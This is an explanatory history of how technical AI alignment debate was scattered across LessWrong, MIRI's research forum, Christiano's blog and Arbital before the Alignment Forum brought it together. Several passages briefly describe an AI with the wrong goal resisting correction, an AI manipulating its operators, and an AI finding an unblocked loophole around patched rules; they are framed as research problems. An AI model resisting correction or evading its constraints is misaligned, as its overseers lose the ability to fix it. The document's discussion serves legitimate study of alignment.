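# How technical AI alignment debate was scattered across blogs, Arbital and forums, and gathered into the Alignment Forum

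## The researchers, the sites and the question

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems, including very capable ones, pursue what their developers or users intend. A highly competent system can still fail at this. LaVictoire (2015), in *Welcome, new contributors!*, described the danger as a machine "getting stuck on some proxy for the real goal". For instance, a program rewarded for high customer satisfaction scores might learn to send the survey only to customers who are already happy.

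Paul Christiano, whose arguments with other researchers recur throughout this history, defines "alignment" more narrowly. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) he calls an AI aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. He compares it to a human assistant who tries his best but buys apples for an employer who prefers oranges. Christiano still counts the assistant as aligned, because the mistake comes from what he knows, not from his motives. Christiano admits that the definition is "extremely imprecise". Nobody has a good account of what an AI system is "trying" to do, and he thinks it is a mistake to infer this from the objective that engineers trained it on. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, for example, but most people do not try to maximize it.

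The name of the problem took years to settle. In *Welcome!*, Fallenstein (2014) wrote of "Friendly AI research", and a few months later, on the same site, LaVictoire wrote of "value alignment". Christiano first used "control problem", a term from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* that also covers measures such as locking an AI in a secure box. He switched to "alignment" in 2017 after an email thread with several of the people he was arguing with, but later thought he had misunderstood their use of the word, which was broader than his. The two sides of a long public argument had therefore been using the same name for different problems, and outsiders could not have caught the misunderstanding because it began in private email.

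### The people

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it, and he and Nate Soares worked there on the theory of aligned agents, where an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. Their approach, agent foundations, studies idealized mathematical models of agents in order to understand advanced AI before anyone builds it. Two of the problems on LaVictoire's list are logical uncertainty and corrigibility. Logical uncertainty is the problem of how a machine should bet on a mathematical statement it has neither proved nor refuted. Standard probability theory doesn't settle this, because it assumes a reasoner who sees every logical consequence of what it knows, which no real machine can do. Corrigibility is the problem of designing a system that has no incentive to resist correction by its developers.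 A system with the wrong goal normally has that incentive, since it would no longer pursue the goal after being corrected.

Benja Fallenstein and Jessica Taylor also did research at MIRI. Taylor later wrote a long comparison of MIRI's outlook with Christiano's, which makes her a useful source on both.

Christiano is a theoretical computer scientist. He finished his doctorate at Berkeley in 2017 and worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, where he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgments of its output. MIRI already knew his work by 2015, when its *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* listed an article of his alongside work by Soares and Fallenstein.

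Wei Dai belonged to neither camp and argued with both. His home page, *Wei Dai*, lists b-money, an early scheme for digital cash, and work on cryptography. In August 2009 he published the idea behind updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the rule for acting that works out best overall and keeps to that rule whatever it later observes. *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* shows him writing on a series of mailing lists from 1994 until he moved to LessWrong in 2009.

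The main dispute among these people was about where aligned AI should come from. In machine learning, engineers set an objective, and an algorithm searches for a system that scores well on it by adjusting a huge number of internal settings. The resulting system is "messy", meaning that it works but nobody can say in detail how. Christiano wanted a general method for turning any messy system into an aligned one that was equally capable. He thought people were likely to build messy systems, and that a safe but weak alternative would lose out to them. MIRI's researchers thought that a system whose reasoning nobody understands gives no good grounds for trusting its aims, so they wanted to work out a clean theory of reasoning first and develop AI from that. Dai thought both sides were too optimistic. The answer mattered in practice because it guided how a very small field spent its time.

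### The places

For some years the natural place for an argument like this was LessWrong, a group blog and forum that Yudkowsky founded in 2009. He added his own essays from an earlier blog, Overcoming Bias. The site's stated subject was how to reason well, and AI was discussed there largely because Yudkowsky and many of his readers cared about it. Rice, in *Timeline of decision theory*, treats LessWrong as the center of work on the new decision theories in the years after its founding. But a commenter on *New forum for MIRI research* (2015) recalled that academics sent to LessWrong by people around MIRI had wondered why decision theory shared a site with polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter.

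LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* puts the site's peak of activity in 2011 to 2013 and its low point in 2016 and 2017. Accounts of the cause differ slightly. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *History of Less Wrong*, core members were meeting more in person in the San Francisco Bay Area, writers wanted blogs where they didn't have to ask whether a topic was allowed, and MIRI had enough supporters that Yudkowsky could return to AI research. The reference page on LessWrong at the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, instead attributes the decline to Yudkowsky's fan fiction and to the departure of Scott Alexander, a popular contributor, who left for his own blog. Bloom recalls in *A brief history of LessWrong* (2019) that by 2015 the site had a fraction of its former activity and some people had declared it dead. A new team under Oliver Habryka took over in 2017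 and opened a rebuilt version, LessWrong 2.0.

Part of the technical discussion had moved off LessWrong before its decline, while the site was still growing. By April 2010 a private mailing list called decision-theory-workshop was in use. That month Gary Drescher, who had written a book on the philosophy of choice, sent the list a puzzle. A predictor fills a box with money only if it foresees that an agent will take that box and leave a second, smaller prize alone. An agent powerful enough to simulate the predictor works out what the predictor will do, treats the contents of the box as fixed, and takes both the box and the smaller prize. The predictor can foresee this, so it leaves the box empty, and a less powerful agent may end up with more money. The puzzle became public thirteen months later, when Slepnev posted it on LessWrong in *Example decision theory problem* (2011) and asked whether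 the group should open up or "keep working as a small clique". One commenter voted for opening up because email was harder to follow and the clique could go weeks without a message.

Another idea took longer to become public. Dai proposed a revision of his decision theory to the list in 2011, and by Rice's account Slepnev described it publicly in September 2013. When a similar idea came up on MIRI's forum in November 2016, Dai commented that he had suggested it to the list five years before and that others had made similar proposals since. The list's privacy can't be the only reason the idea came up again, since it had been public for three years by then.

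By May 2014 the list was dormant. The LessWrong post *Announcing a google group for technical discussion of FAI* (friendly AI) (2014) proposed a new email group because so little technical discussion was left on the site. Another user pointed out that a decision theory group already existed, which the organizer had never heard of.

These are the venues that matter for the rest of the story:

| Venue | Dates | What it was |
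|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | 2009 to the present; new version in late 2017 | Open group blog and forum, with AI as one subject among many |
| Private mailing list | In use by April 2010, dormant by May 2014 | Email group for a small circle working on decision theory |
| Christiano's blog | From about 2014 | His own essays on alignment, on the publishing site Medium |
| Agent Foundations Forum | First post November 2014, public launch March 2015, active until 2018 | MIRI's research forum, public to read, members only to post |
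| Arbital | 2015 to 2017 | Site for explanations and structured debate, begun by Alexei Andreev and Yudkowsky |
| Alignment Forum | Beta July 2018, full launch October 2018, still running | The LessWrong team's site for alignment researchers, with every item also on LessWrong |

The Alignment Forum replaced MIRI's forum, according to the EA Forum's page on it, and MIRI published a guest post by Habryka about the launch on its own blog (MIRI 2018). For much of 2015 to 2017, then, anyone who wanted to keep up with the debate had to follow four public sites, and still missed what people said by email or in person.

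### What a working reply needs

Several sites are not a problem in themselves. Biologists publish in hundreds of journals and still manage to answer one another. What matters is whether an objection reaches the people who need it, and the test for that used from here on is a homemade one, which none of the participants proposed. A public reply works if:

1. The critic sees the argument.
2. The critic may reply where the argument stands.
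3. The author notices the reply.
4. Third parties can find both the argument and the reply.

Outsiders never see an argument made on a private list. They can read one on a members-only forum, but an outsider with a good objection has to post it somewhere else and hope the author looks there. On a personal blog with comments, the author will probably notice a reply, unless the critic prefers to write on his own site.

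The requirement about third parties is easy to underrate because the two people arguing don't notice when it is unmet. Two researchers who have lunch every week can raise and answer objections faster than they could on any website. But a student in another country who has thought of the same objection can't hear those conversations, and may spend a month reconstructing them. Finding only half of an exchange can be worse than finding none, because an essay with no link to its rebuttal looks unanswered.

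These conditions cover only the mechanics of exchange. A reply can meet all of them and still be bad, or be good but go unanswered because the author has no time. To judge whether an argument makes progress, it helps to separate three grades of resolution.

Take two engineers who disagree about an old bridge. One wants to repair it and the other to replace it. The lowest grade is that both sides have written down their positions: each engineer writes a memo, and a colleague who has met neither of them can say what each believes and why. The middle grade is that both sides agree on the crux, the point on which the disagreement turns, so that settling it would change at least one side's conclusion. The engineers discover that they would both choose repair if the steel in the piers had twenty years left in it, and both choose replacement if it did not. They still disagree, but now about steel.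 The highest grade is that one side changes its mind or events settle the matter. A laboratory tests the steel and gives it nine years, and the engineer who wanted repairs gives way. (Or a flood carries off the bridge, which also settles it.)

Disputes don't have to go through these grades in order. People sometimes change their minds without finding the crux, and an event can end an argument that nobody wrote down properly.

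### The question

The argument between Christiano and MIRI progressed slowly. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, interviewed him in 2019, when the Alignment Forum had been open for most of a year. The summary at the top of *Conversation with Paul Christiano* mentions many remaining disagreements with MIRI that "are messy and haven't been made precise". On many points, the two sides had evidently not yet agreed on what their disagreement depended on.

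Scattering is the obvious explanation, but not the only one. Fallenstein admitted in 2014 that MIRI had results it had not written up, because it was hard to supply the motivation and background strangers would need. A better website would not have helped much with those. A reader of the same post warned that mathematical discussion is slow wherever it happens, since proposals take so long to write and digest. Some of the disagreement also rested on hunches about which problems have solutions at all, and such hunches are hard to put into words. Much of the evidence that might have settled the disagreement, about how very capable learned systems behave, did not exist in 2015.

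The question is whether scattering or something else slowed the resolution of the dispute. If scattering was the main cause, the dispute should have moved faster once the researchers had a shared site. If the main causes were unwritten arguments and missing evidence, the new forum should have helped readers but done little to bring the disputants closer to agreement. The comparison is imperfect because AI changed so much after 2018 that a late agreement might be due more to the new systems than to the new site.

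## MIRI's forum and Christiano's blog, 2014 to 2015

Many of the people on the private decision theory list also wrote on LessWrong, and one LessWrong user thought the list had therefore drawn attention away from the site. Another user hadn't known that the list existed and asked for a link to its archives. The commenter who voted for opening up in 2011 conceded that the average standard would fall, but still expected more good contributions in total, because readers could vote the clear ones up and the muddled ones down. Four years later, MIRI chose instead to do the sorting before people contributed.

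By 2014 some people doubted that LessWrong wanted technical material at all. The organizer of that year's new email group argued in *Announcing a google group for technical discussion of FAI* that relevant posts would get lost among everything else on the site. The organizer added that at least five readers seemed to think technical discussion didn't belong there. (This was apparently a count of downvotes, and another user downvoted the organizer for reading too much into them.)

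MIRI's forum opened that November without a name. Fallenstein, who credited Slepnev with the initial push, explained in *Welcome!* that Friendly AI research "has never been entirely on topic" at LessWrong. Only invited people could post or comment, and Fallenstein did not expect to accept outside contributions before early 2015. Fallenstein hoped people from outside MIRI would join in and Yudkowsky and Soares would find time to post occasionally.

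MIRI had good reason to start with a small group, whose members already knew the background it would have had to explain to strangers. Fallenstein planned to post, for example, an idea for a "safe" oracle, a system that predicts events but has no incentive to manipulate its operators into being easier to predict. Fallenstein warned that the idea had known problems and probably some unknown ones. A journal would not publish such a half-finished proposal, and a general audience might not follow it, but a dozen informed readers could improve it. When MIRI announced the forum publicly on March 18, 2015, its list of recommended posts included one by Fallenstein on predictors that don't try to manipulate people.

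### A transparent box

A few days before the launch, the administrators told existing members that their ideal was "a transparent box where high-quality conversation happens", with a mechanism for carefully admitting new people. In his public post *Welcome, new contributors!*, LaVictoire similarly wrote that MIRI wanted high-quality mathematical collaboration that newcomers could find and join directly.

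Much of the plan came from advice by David Zureick-Brown and Anton Geraschenko, the founders of MathOverflow. On that site, research mathematicians ask and answer questions, and users earn privileges as others vote for their contributions. A LessWrong user who worked on decision theory had already posted two short mathematical questions there, and other users solved both within an hour. But he said the bottleneck was turning a problem about rational agents into a mathematical question, which he found slow and difficult.

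The comparison between MIRI's forum and MathOverflow has limits. Voters on MathOverflow can usually recognize a good answer because the question is exact. Much of Christiano's disagreement with MIRI was about which questions deserved work, and even experts can't check an answer to that line by line. MIRI's forum also didn't make newcomers' contributions public from the start, as MathOverflow does with their questions.

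Imagine a statistician called Marta who has no contacts in Berkeley. In April 2015 she reads a post on the forum and sees that one of its assumptions is false. Under the rules that the administrators had announced, her criticism would travel like this:

1. Marta signs up with a Facebook account. The administrators required one to reduce spam, and hoped to add other ways of registering when they had time to program them. If she doesn't use Facebook, she can go no further.
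2. She publishes her criticism on Medium or a blog of her own, and posts a link to it on the forum with a title. An objection that fits in two sentences now needs an essay around it, and she may not bother. (The administrators' follow-up note mentioned "comments and links" from non-members, so she may have had the option of commenting directly. A comment would have gone through the same steps.)
3. Only Marta and the members can see the link. If no member looks at it, or the author of the post is away that week, nothing happens, and other readers never learn that anyone objected.
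4. One member clicks Like. Members may now reply to her, but the public still can't see the exchange. It can stop here with the objection raised and answered, and nobody outside the forum any the wiser.
5. A second member clicks Like, and everything becomes public.
6. After Marta has posted "a few" links to good work of her own, the administrators invite her to become a member. They hadn't fixed the number and were still working out the details, so she can't know how close she is.

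The weak point was the first Like, which on most sites only shows approval but here also gave members permission to answer. If the original poster thought Marta was wrong and could explain why, he had to wait for another member to like her criticism, or like it himself in order to refute it. A public answer to a mistaken objection is especially useful when many readers share the mistake, but under these rules such an objection was among the least likely to get one. Marta also couldn't tell whether her objection was bad or was good but unnoticed, because either way she would see her own link and no response.

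The rules allowed these delays, but they don't show how often delays occurred. Probably few people could give a Like, since the eight posts that MIRI picked out at the launch had only six authors. In a group that small, one enthusiastic member could clear the queue every morning, but the queue could also stall during a month when members were busy.

Members had none of these problems, even when they disagreed with MIRI. Christiano wrote one of the eight posts, on "stable self-improvement", the problem of building an agent that can modify itself and still keep its goal. No agent can formally trust its own reasoning in general, so it is hard to see how it could trust a modified version of itself. In an essay with nearly the same title, *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, Christiano wrote that this seemed to be a primary focus of MIRI's work, and he questioned the emphasis. MIRI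 was therefore advertising its forum with a post by one of its main critics. Under the membership rule, the administrators chose people they knew to be competent, whatever their opinions.

So the arrangement disadvantaged competent people whom nobody at MIRI had heard of. It also spared a handful of researchers from reading bad arguments by strangers, a benefit that anyone who has moderated an open forum will take seriously. Still, the administrators could probably have kept most of that benefit with less harm to unknown contributors. They borrowed the idea of posting bare links from Hacker News, a technology news site where a new link is immediately public on a page that few people read, and moves to the front page if enough of them vote for it. A separate public page for unvetted links would have kept the main page just as clean, and Marta could have sent people to her objection.

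The forum did help outsiders who only wanted to read. According to *New forum for MIRI research*, within four days of the launch Taylor, Fallenstein and LaVictoire had each written a digest of recent work from the forum and elsewhere, including one on corrigibility and related ideas for keeping an AI under control. Getting positions written down is the lowest grade of resolution, and a small group with shared background managed it quickly. Bringing in new researchers went less well. In 2018, when the LessWrong team was replacing the forum, Arnold wrote in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* that aspects of the old site's design had made it "harder to onboard new researchers", though he had a reason to dwell on its faults because he was announcing its replacement.

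### What counted as on topic

The administrators' draft sorted subjects into three groups:

| Status | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Definitely on topic | MIRI's own agenda: corrigibility, logical uncertainty, decision theory, naturalized induction, value learning and Vingean reflection |
| Generally on topic | The mathematics of agents that modify themselves, general features of systems of goals, and workable models of anything on MIRI's agenda |
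| Off topic unless tied to a relevant subject | New developments in AI and machine learning, philosophy of mind, mathematical logic, human rationality, effective altruism and existential risks |

Value learning means having a machine work out what people value, because nobody has managed to write it down. Vingean reflection is the study of how an agent can trust a successor that reasons better than it does. Naturalized induction is the study of how an agent can learn about a world that it is part of.

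At the launch, LaVictoire also excluded anything that "cannot (yet) be usefully formalized or modeled mathematically". In the LessWrong thread *New forum for MIRI research*, a commenter pointed out that this would rule out the early work of finding a formalization and might encourage "cargo cult formalization", where a writer adds symbols to an idea to make it look rigorous. LaVictoire changed the phrase to "non-technical philosophizing", which was an improvement.

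Machine learning caused more disagreement. One commenter warned that the wording could put off AI researchers who were sympathetic to safety work. Another wrote, "Well enjoy your anti-rationalist ivory tower; I won't be participating." An organizer apologized but held that the forum had to be about groundwork for safety research that would still hold for AI smarter than humans, and that the internet had plenty of places to discuss the latest techniques. The critic answered that it was a mistake to treat safety research and AI research as separate, and that there wasn't really anywhere to discuss practical safety.

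A researcher who worked for MIRI then described the forum's scope more broadly. A post giving reasons why deep learning systems can or can't learn human values would "definitely be on topic", but a report on how well deep learning performs at standard tasks would not. The distinction is sensible, but it appeared in a comment on another site instead of in the rules.

The thread then turned into an argument about MIRI's whole approach. The critic supposed that recommendation engines at companies like Google and Facebook were showing whisky advertisements to alcoholics. He argued that learning to build an engine that respected its creators' values would help people immediately and teach researchers something about the larger problem. He thought theory and practice nearly always advance together. He expected the first very capable systems to be a jumble of techniques, with little resemblance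 to MIRI's idealized agents with unlimited computing power.

The MIRI researcher agreed that a small demonstration of value learning would be welcome on the forum, and that current algorithms should inform a good part of safety research. But she thought it was easier to solve the problem first for a machine with unlimited computing power and then scale the solution down. She added that a method that worked on the weak systems of the time might fail on a much more capable one, which would face decisions unlike any in its training data. She cited Alan Turing, who worked out the basics of computer science before general-purpose computers existed, as an example of theory coming first. The critic replied that Charles Babbage had designed a general-purpose computer nearly a century before Turing.

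Neither of them changed sides, but they made some progress toward identifying their main disagreement. Both accepted that practical systems matter, and they disagreed about whether solutions for idealized machines would carry over to real ones. Christiano and MIRI were arguing about something close to this. The exchange happened on LessWrong, where anybody could join in, so someone who read only MIRI's forum would have missed a serious challenge to that forum's premise. It would have fitted badly there because the administrators had told members that discussion of the forum itself was usually off topic, and the critic, as a non-member, would have needed two Likes.

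The rules did not exclude Christiano's own proposals, though a newcomer could easily have thought so. In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, he assumes a powerful algorithm for episodic reinforcement learning, in which a program makes separate attempts at a task and learns from its score on each. He then asks how to use that algorithm to build a system that becomes more helpful as it becomes more capable. This is on topic by the MIRI researcher's examples, because it starts from a learning method and asks about safety. MIRI also included a post by LaVictoire on goal stability in machine learning among its eight. Christiano's potential critics were more likely to stay away. Specialists in reinforcement learning could have told him whether his assumptions were realistic, but their own field was on the list of excluded subjects.

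### Christiano's blog

Christiano had his own blog, where none of these rules applied. In *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, he described its contents as "speculations on the design of safe, efficient AI systems"; "AI control" was then his name for alignment. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, supported the blog with a grant. An index dated February 2016 lists 41 essays. Several have a machine learning method in the title, such as "Challenges for safe AI from RL" (reinforcement learning). Others, such as "Indirect decision theory", seem suited to MIRI's forum.

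Christiano used the forum to introduce approval-directed agents, which take whichever action their overseer would rate most highly and do not pursue goals of their own. He explained that he had written his essay about them on Medium "as an experiment", because readers there could comment on individual sentences. He wanted this kind of feedback on his writing and on small points, and suggested keeping "big-picture discussion" on the forum.

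This was a reasonable division of labor, but it split the response to the essay between the two sites. The forum post drew three comments. In one, a reader called the proposal "really interesting" and "a promising direction", then mentioned that most of his inline comments on Medium were more critical. Forum readers had to go to Medium to find his objections, and Medium readers who hadn't seen his praise could have thought him much more hostile to the idea than he was.

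Medium suited quick corrections, because a critic could comment on a specific sentence without needing an invitation or a Like. The blog therefore did better than the forum on the second of the four conditions for a working reply. It was weaker on the fourth, because Medium treated a longer reply as a separate post under the replier's own name, with a link below the original. A debate of several rounds became a chain of posts on different people's pages, which a third party had to follow link by link. The blog also had no shared front page where somebody interested in MIRI's work might come across Christiano's.

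Some time later, Christiano was still unsure how to connect his two audiences. In *My recent posts* he listed for the forum's members at least eight essays he had published on Medium in a month. He thought many of them would be interesting to discuss on the forum, and asked whether it would be better to post a link to each one as he wrote it. Separate links would probably have been better, because comments on eight essays in one thread are hard to follow, and someone searching for one of the essays a year later is unlikely to look under a title like "My recent posts".

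Christiano's ideas got much less public discussion than MIRI's. Dai later estimated the difference as at least a factor of ten, and worried that Christiano's approach looked more promising only because fewer people had criticized it. His estimate was an impression rather than a count, and people had started discussing MIRI's questions on LessWrong several years earlier. Dai also noticed that several people, some of them at MIRI, had apparently looked into Christiano's approach without writing down their criticisms. Access rules can't explain this, since MIRI's researchers could post on their own forum and anyone could comment on Medium.

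## Arbital's attempt to organize explanation and debate, 2015 to 2017

Yudkowsky thought a better website could do a lot for arguments that people were willing to write down. In the summer of 2014 he described his idea to Alexei Andreev, a programmer. Andreev looked into earlier projects for mapping out knowledge, found that nearly all of them were defunct, and turned him down. In January 2015, tired of looking for a startup idea of his own, Andreev changed his mind. He reasoned that at worst he would build a tool that only Yudkowsky found useful, which is roughly what happened for alignment.

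In Arbital's *Solving online explanations*, Yudkowsky wrote that before Wikipedia, people could have huge arguments about the population of Melbourne, and now they look it up. He wanted Arbital to do the same for disputed questions, so that "an argument only needs to happen once", with all its branches in one place and some indication of who believes what. Andreev (2016), in *Fixing online discussion*, went further and predicted that Arbital would "settle unresolved questions", such as whether vitamin D3 is a better supplement than vitamin D2. At the time, the site had a basic comment system but none of the other features he described.

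### Five problems in order

By the summer of 2015 Andreev had begun to grasp the whole plan, which divided the work into five problems. He and Yudkowsky meant to solve them roughly in this order, with some overlap:

1. Explanations. Each page would explain one concept, and the site would choose a sequence of pages for each reader according to what that reader already knew.
2. Debate. People would comment on pages and blog posts, and each discussion would have one home.
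3. Notifications. Users would hear about new replies, edits and articles that concerned them.
4. Rating. The site would work out which pages and comments were good, even if people tried to game it.
5. Karma. The site would rate the users themselves, and their ratings would affect what they could do.

Arbital began with explanations because Yudkowsky saw them as a step toward less repetitive arguments. Bayes' rule, for example, tells people how far to revise a belief when they see new evidence. If anyone confused about it could go to one place on the site and find a version suited to their level of mathematics, people would have one less thing to argue about from scratch.

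Yudkowsky wrote that only selected invitees could comment or edit for the time being, because Arbital didn't yet have features for managing a crowd, such as karma thresholds. But karma was last on the team's list of five hard problems. If they kept to that order, the site would stay largely closed until they had solved the other four without many users to learn from.

### Pages, comments and claims

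Yudkowsky argued on his Arbital page "Nearest unblocked strategy" that if designers patch an AI's goals to rule out one bad plan, a capable AI will probably find the next-best plan, which they forgot to rule out. When someone proposed making an AI safe by forbidding it to kill anyone, he could link to that page instead of explaining the idea again, and a reader who had forgotten it could hover over the link for a summary. A critic who thought the idea was wrong could object on the page itself, where everyone who later followed a link would find the objection. On a blog, the same idea may appear in ten essays, and readers of the other nine won't see a rebuttal posted under one.

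A concept could also have several versions, called "lenses" in Arbital's help pages. A lens presented another page's content from a different angle, so a mathematician and a beginner could each read about the same concept at a suitable level.

Arbital's closest feature to debate was the claim, a page with a proposition that users voted on by giving a probability or marking how much they agreed. Bloggers could reuse a claim and its discussion in different posts. *By Likes*, an archived index of Arbital, lists claims about charity fundraising, vitamin D and whether page titles should always begin with a capital letter. Eric Rogstad, who joined the team in 2016, contributed a claim that a colony away from Earth would protect people from AI about as well as "a warm scarf".

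The team rejected argument trees, in which an assertion branches into arguments for and against, and those into rebuttals. When a reader hoped for one in the comments on *What's up with Arbital?* (2017), Andreev's progress report on LessWrong, Andreev answered that such trees are hard to read and laborious to create and maintain. He thought claims had been "moderately successful". The team also considered comments built around double crux, a technique in which two people look for a point that would change both their minds, but never got to them. Claims could record where people stood, the lowest grade of resolution, and double crux comments might have helped people reach the middle grade.

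### What 99% meant

Users could already vote on some Arbital pages in 2015, a year before the team rebuilt the site around claims. One such page, *Orthogonality Thesis*, argues that "there can exist arbitrarily intelligent agents pursuing any kind of goal", even one as pointless as making paperclips. If this is true, intelligence alone won't make a very capable AI kind, so its developers have to get its goal right.

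The page uses a thought experiment in which aliens offer a fortune for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make lots of them, while still meeting needs such as eating. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could therefore work it out too. It also wouldn't drop the goal on reflection, because it would foresee that a future self with a different goal would make fewer paperclips. The weak form of the thesis is only that such an agent is possible. The strong form adds that the agent needn't be inefficient or twisted in any way, so wanting paperclips wouldn't make it less intelligent.

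On December 28, 2015, Christiano (2015) commented that the voters' confidence surprised him. They had put the thesis at 99%, and he couldn't tell what they were so sure of. A very crude search might pursue any goal if it had unlimited computing power, but that says nothing about agents that use their resources well. Over several comments he reacted differently to different readings:

| What the proposition might mean | Christiano's reaction to 99% |
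|---|---|
| With unlimited computing power, an agent could pursue any goal | Probably true, but he wouldn't go as high as 99% |
| An agent with any goal could be half as efficient as the best agents | At least "very likely", but 99% is much too high |
| An agent with any goal could get as close as you like to full efficiency as it became more sophisticated | "clearly crazy" |

Yudkowsky had yet another reading in mind, in which a paperclip maximizer reaches 95% of the cognitive efficiency of any other agent with the same resources. He replied that he hadn't said 99% lightly, and worried that he and Christiano weren't talking about the same thing. He listed four statements, most of them guesses at what Christiano was thinking, and asked which ones sounded right.

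One statement was about how much a 5% loss of efficiency would hurt an AI with human values that had to compete with others. In Christiano's rough model, two projects race, the more productive one takes over the world, and luck commonly doubles or halves a project's productivity. A project with a 5% handicap still wins about 48% of the time. (If the logarithm of each project's productivity varies normally with a standard deviation of ln 2, the gap between the two has a standard deviation of √2 × ln 2, or about 0.98. The handicap shifts the average gap by only ln 0.95, or about −0.05.) He called the loss "regrettable" but far from catastrophic.

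In only a handful of comments, two people found out that they had attached different meanings to the same sentence, but they got little help from the site. Arbital had no threaded replies, so Christiano had to copy Yudkowsky's statements into a new comment to answer them. He had also wondered whether he was supposed to add counterarguments to the article itself, which didn't feel natural. Andreev told him to write a separate comment for each objection, or a new page if he wanted something long that people could vote on. Andreev admitted that the site lacked "intuitive support for arguments", because the team had spent the year on explanation.

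Christiano didn't think this disagreement was important, and said he mostly wanted to give Yudkowsky a hard time about the 99%. He also mentioned in passing that he suspected he might be more pessimistic than Yudkowsky about the technical problem of controlling AI, and that his optimism came from faith in humanity and the AI community. This remark was more important for understanding why the two men disagreed about alignment, but few people would have looked for it in the comments on a page about paperclips.

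Ambiguity remained a problem after claims became the site's main feature. One user complained that he couldn't learn anything from votes on a claim containing the word "many", because he didn't know whether voters took it to mean 5, 50 or 500. *By Likes* includes a claim by Eric Bruylant, who worked on Arbital's community, that claims are significantly more useful when they are unambiguous, which he specified in a footnote as at least 30% more valuable. Andreev contributed a claim proposing that the site hide votes from users until they had voted, so that early votes wouldn't influence later ones.

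### Mathematics, money and the turn to debate

At the end of 2015 Andreev opened a private beta for MIRI. He was excited for people other than Yudkowsky to use the site, but many months passed before they slowly began to. The delay mattered more to Andreev, who wanted early users so he could check that he was building the right thing. Yudkowsky thought that people couldn't give useful feedback on a product they hadn't seen working, and that he could bring users in as soon as it was ready. By Andreev's account, it was never ready enough to test whether Yudkowsky could do so.

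Rogstad and Stephanie Zolayvar joined around April 2016, and the team turned to mathematics because they doubted that a site about AI safety, written mostly by Yudkowsky, would be widely used or respected. Arbital's blog describes a writing party where invited guests wrote some of the first pages. Yudkowsky wrote a guide to Bayes' rule, and Soares wrote one to logarithms. By August, Andreev's front page, *Arbital* (2015), offered intuitive explanations for "everything", with that word crossed out and replaced with "math".

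At the site's height, about a dozen regulars wrote a few pages every week, and roughly 50 to 200 people a day read it. Most readers arrived through a redirect from Yudkowsky's old guide to Bayes' theorem, so they weren't looking for alignment. In August 2016 the company raised $300,000 from about nine investors, most of whom invested because of Yudkowsky. Around the same time, the team concluded that things were going badly. They relied on Yudkowsky, the only person using the product seriously, to decide which features to build and how, but he wasn't in the office every day. They decided to run Arbital themselves and consult him occasionally.

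Since the Arbital team couldn't find enough people to write mathematics, they skipped ahead to debate. In December 2016 Andreev and Bruylant argued in *Arbital as single conversational locus* that the same debate was going on in dozens of places, each with only some of the relevant claims, which made the missing ones hard to spot. The team had three full-time engineers and enough money for at least a year. Andreev's "best guess" was that LessWrong would eventually become an archive and Arbital its official replacement, though replacing LessWrong was "not an explicit goal" according to another Arbital page about the plan. For the moment, they would run a closed beta called Arbital Labs and accept people a few at a time. People outside the beta could write on Arbital, but the team did not promise to list their work in the Labs feed.

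This phase lasted only a few months. Early in 2017 Andreev burned out and spent a month playing video games. He came back convinced that the plan would fail. Rogstad and Zolayvar wanted to continue with it, and after long discussions they left. Andreev spent the rest of the year on a new blogging platform, which he hoped to offer first to mathematicians, before he gave up and began closing the company.

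### Unwilling writers or a locked door

Andreev blamed people's reluctance to do the work, including his own. People told him they would love a debate platform, but he eventually realized that they imagined somebody else writing the content while they read some of it and maybe left a comment or two. In *What's up with Arbital?* he hesitated to call this a problem because he thought that would be like calling gravity a problem. He later added that someone with a spare 15 minutes will usually spend it on Facebook rather than creating claims and linking them to a blog post.

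Several commenters disagreed. One described Arbital as a "non-promoted invite-only platform" whose makers thought it had failed for lack of contributors. Another had tried and failed to make an account. Andreev replied that the site was not invite-only, since anyone could start a blog there and propose comments on other people's. But a blog's owner had to approve each comment, so critics needed permission from the person they were criticizing. Andreev conceded that the team had worried about trolls "somewhat prematurely" and had probably made a mistake about openness. He thought the biggest problem was that the team had never decided what it wanted users to do.

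Two small incidents in that thread support the commenters. One commenter had seen a team member share an Arbital post on Facebook, and he replied there instead of on Arbital because Arbital didn't show him a box to type in. Another said he could be persuaded to start writing about set theory. Andreev told him to go for it if he wanted to, but added that he was "not into persuading people."

Andreev's explanation fits Arbital's work on mathematics better than its work on debate. In 2016 the team sought writers for the mathematics by contacting forums and individuals, and Yudkowsky promoted the site on Facebook, but only about a dozen people became regulars. For debate, the team approached just a few people. Andreev argued that these people were already keen bloggers, so less keen people would have done even less. That doesn't follow, because a blogger with an audience has little reason to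 move, whereas a student with a good objection and no audience might have welcomed a place to post it. Andreev later counted the activity on LessWrong 2.0 as some evidence against his view, though he still doubted that most people would do the extra work of setting out detailed models with explicit claims.

Arbital probably also gave people too little reward for writing. One mathematician, who never wrote the explanations the team had asked him for, compared Arbital with a site where he answered people's questions. On that site, someone wanted his answer and soon thanked him for it. Yudkowsky said his full design would have given people incentives to write, but that the project ran out of time before anyone built those features.

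One of Andreev's regrets was not pushing to move MIRI's forum onto Arbital after the private beta. He had instead kept to a plan in which discussion had to wait for explanations. The forum's members were easy to reach and already argued in writing, so they wouldn't have needed to be talked into a new habit. Their posts could have linked to Yudkowsky's pages on the concepts they used. The move would have been an easy way to test demand, although Arbital at that point could barely handle a conversation between two people, and the members might well have asked for their old forum back.

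### Yudkowsky's pages

Yudkowsky was still writing about alignment on Arbital in 2017 and relied heavily on its features. He wrote about a quarter of a million words there, by the estimate in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (2025), which announced the move of the site's public content. His name is on most of the alignment pages in the index *By Likes*. Soares wrote the one on corrigibility, and the index also lists several essays by Christiano, who argued with Yudkowsky on other Arbital pages.

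Yudkowsky's pages stated one side's position more thoroughly than almost anything else in the field, but they were easy to miss. One LessWrong user searched that site for links to Arbital and found none outside the LessWrong wiki. Another user had in fact linked to one of the pages in a post, but he had come across Arbital by accident, when someone on MIRI's forum mentioned that Yudkowsky was writing there.

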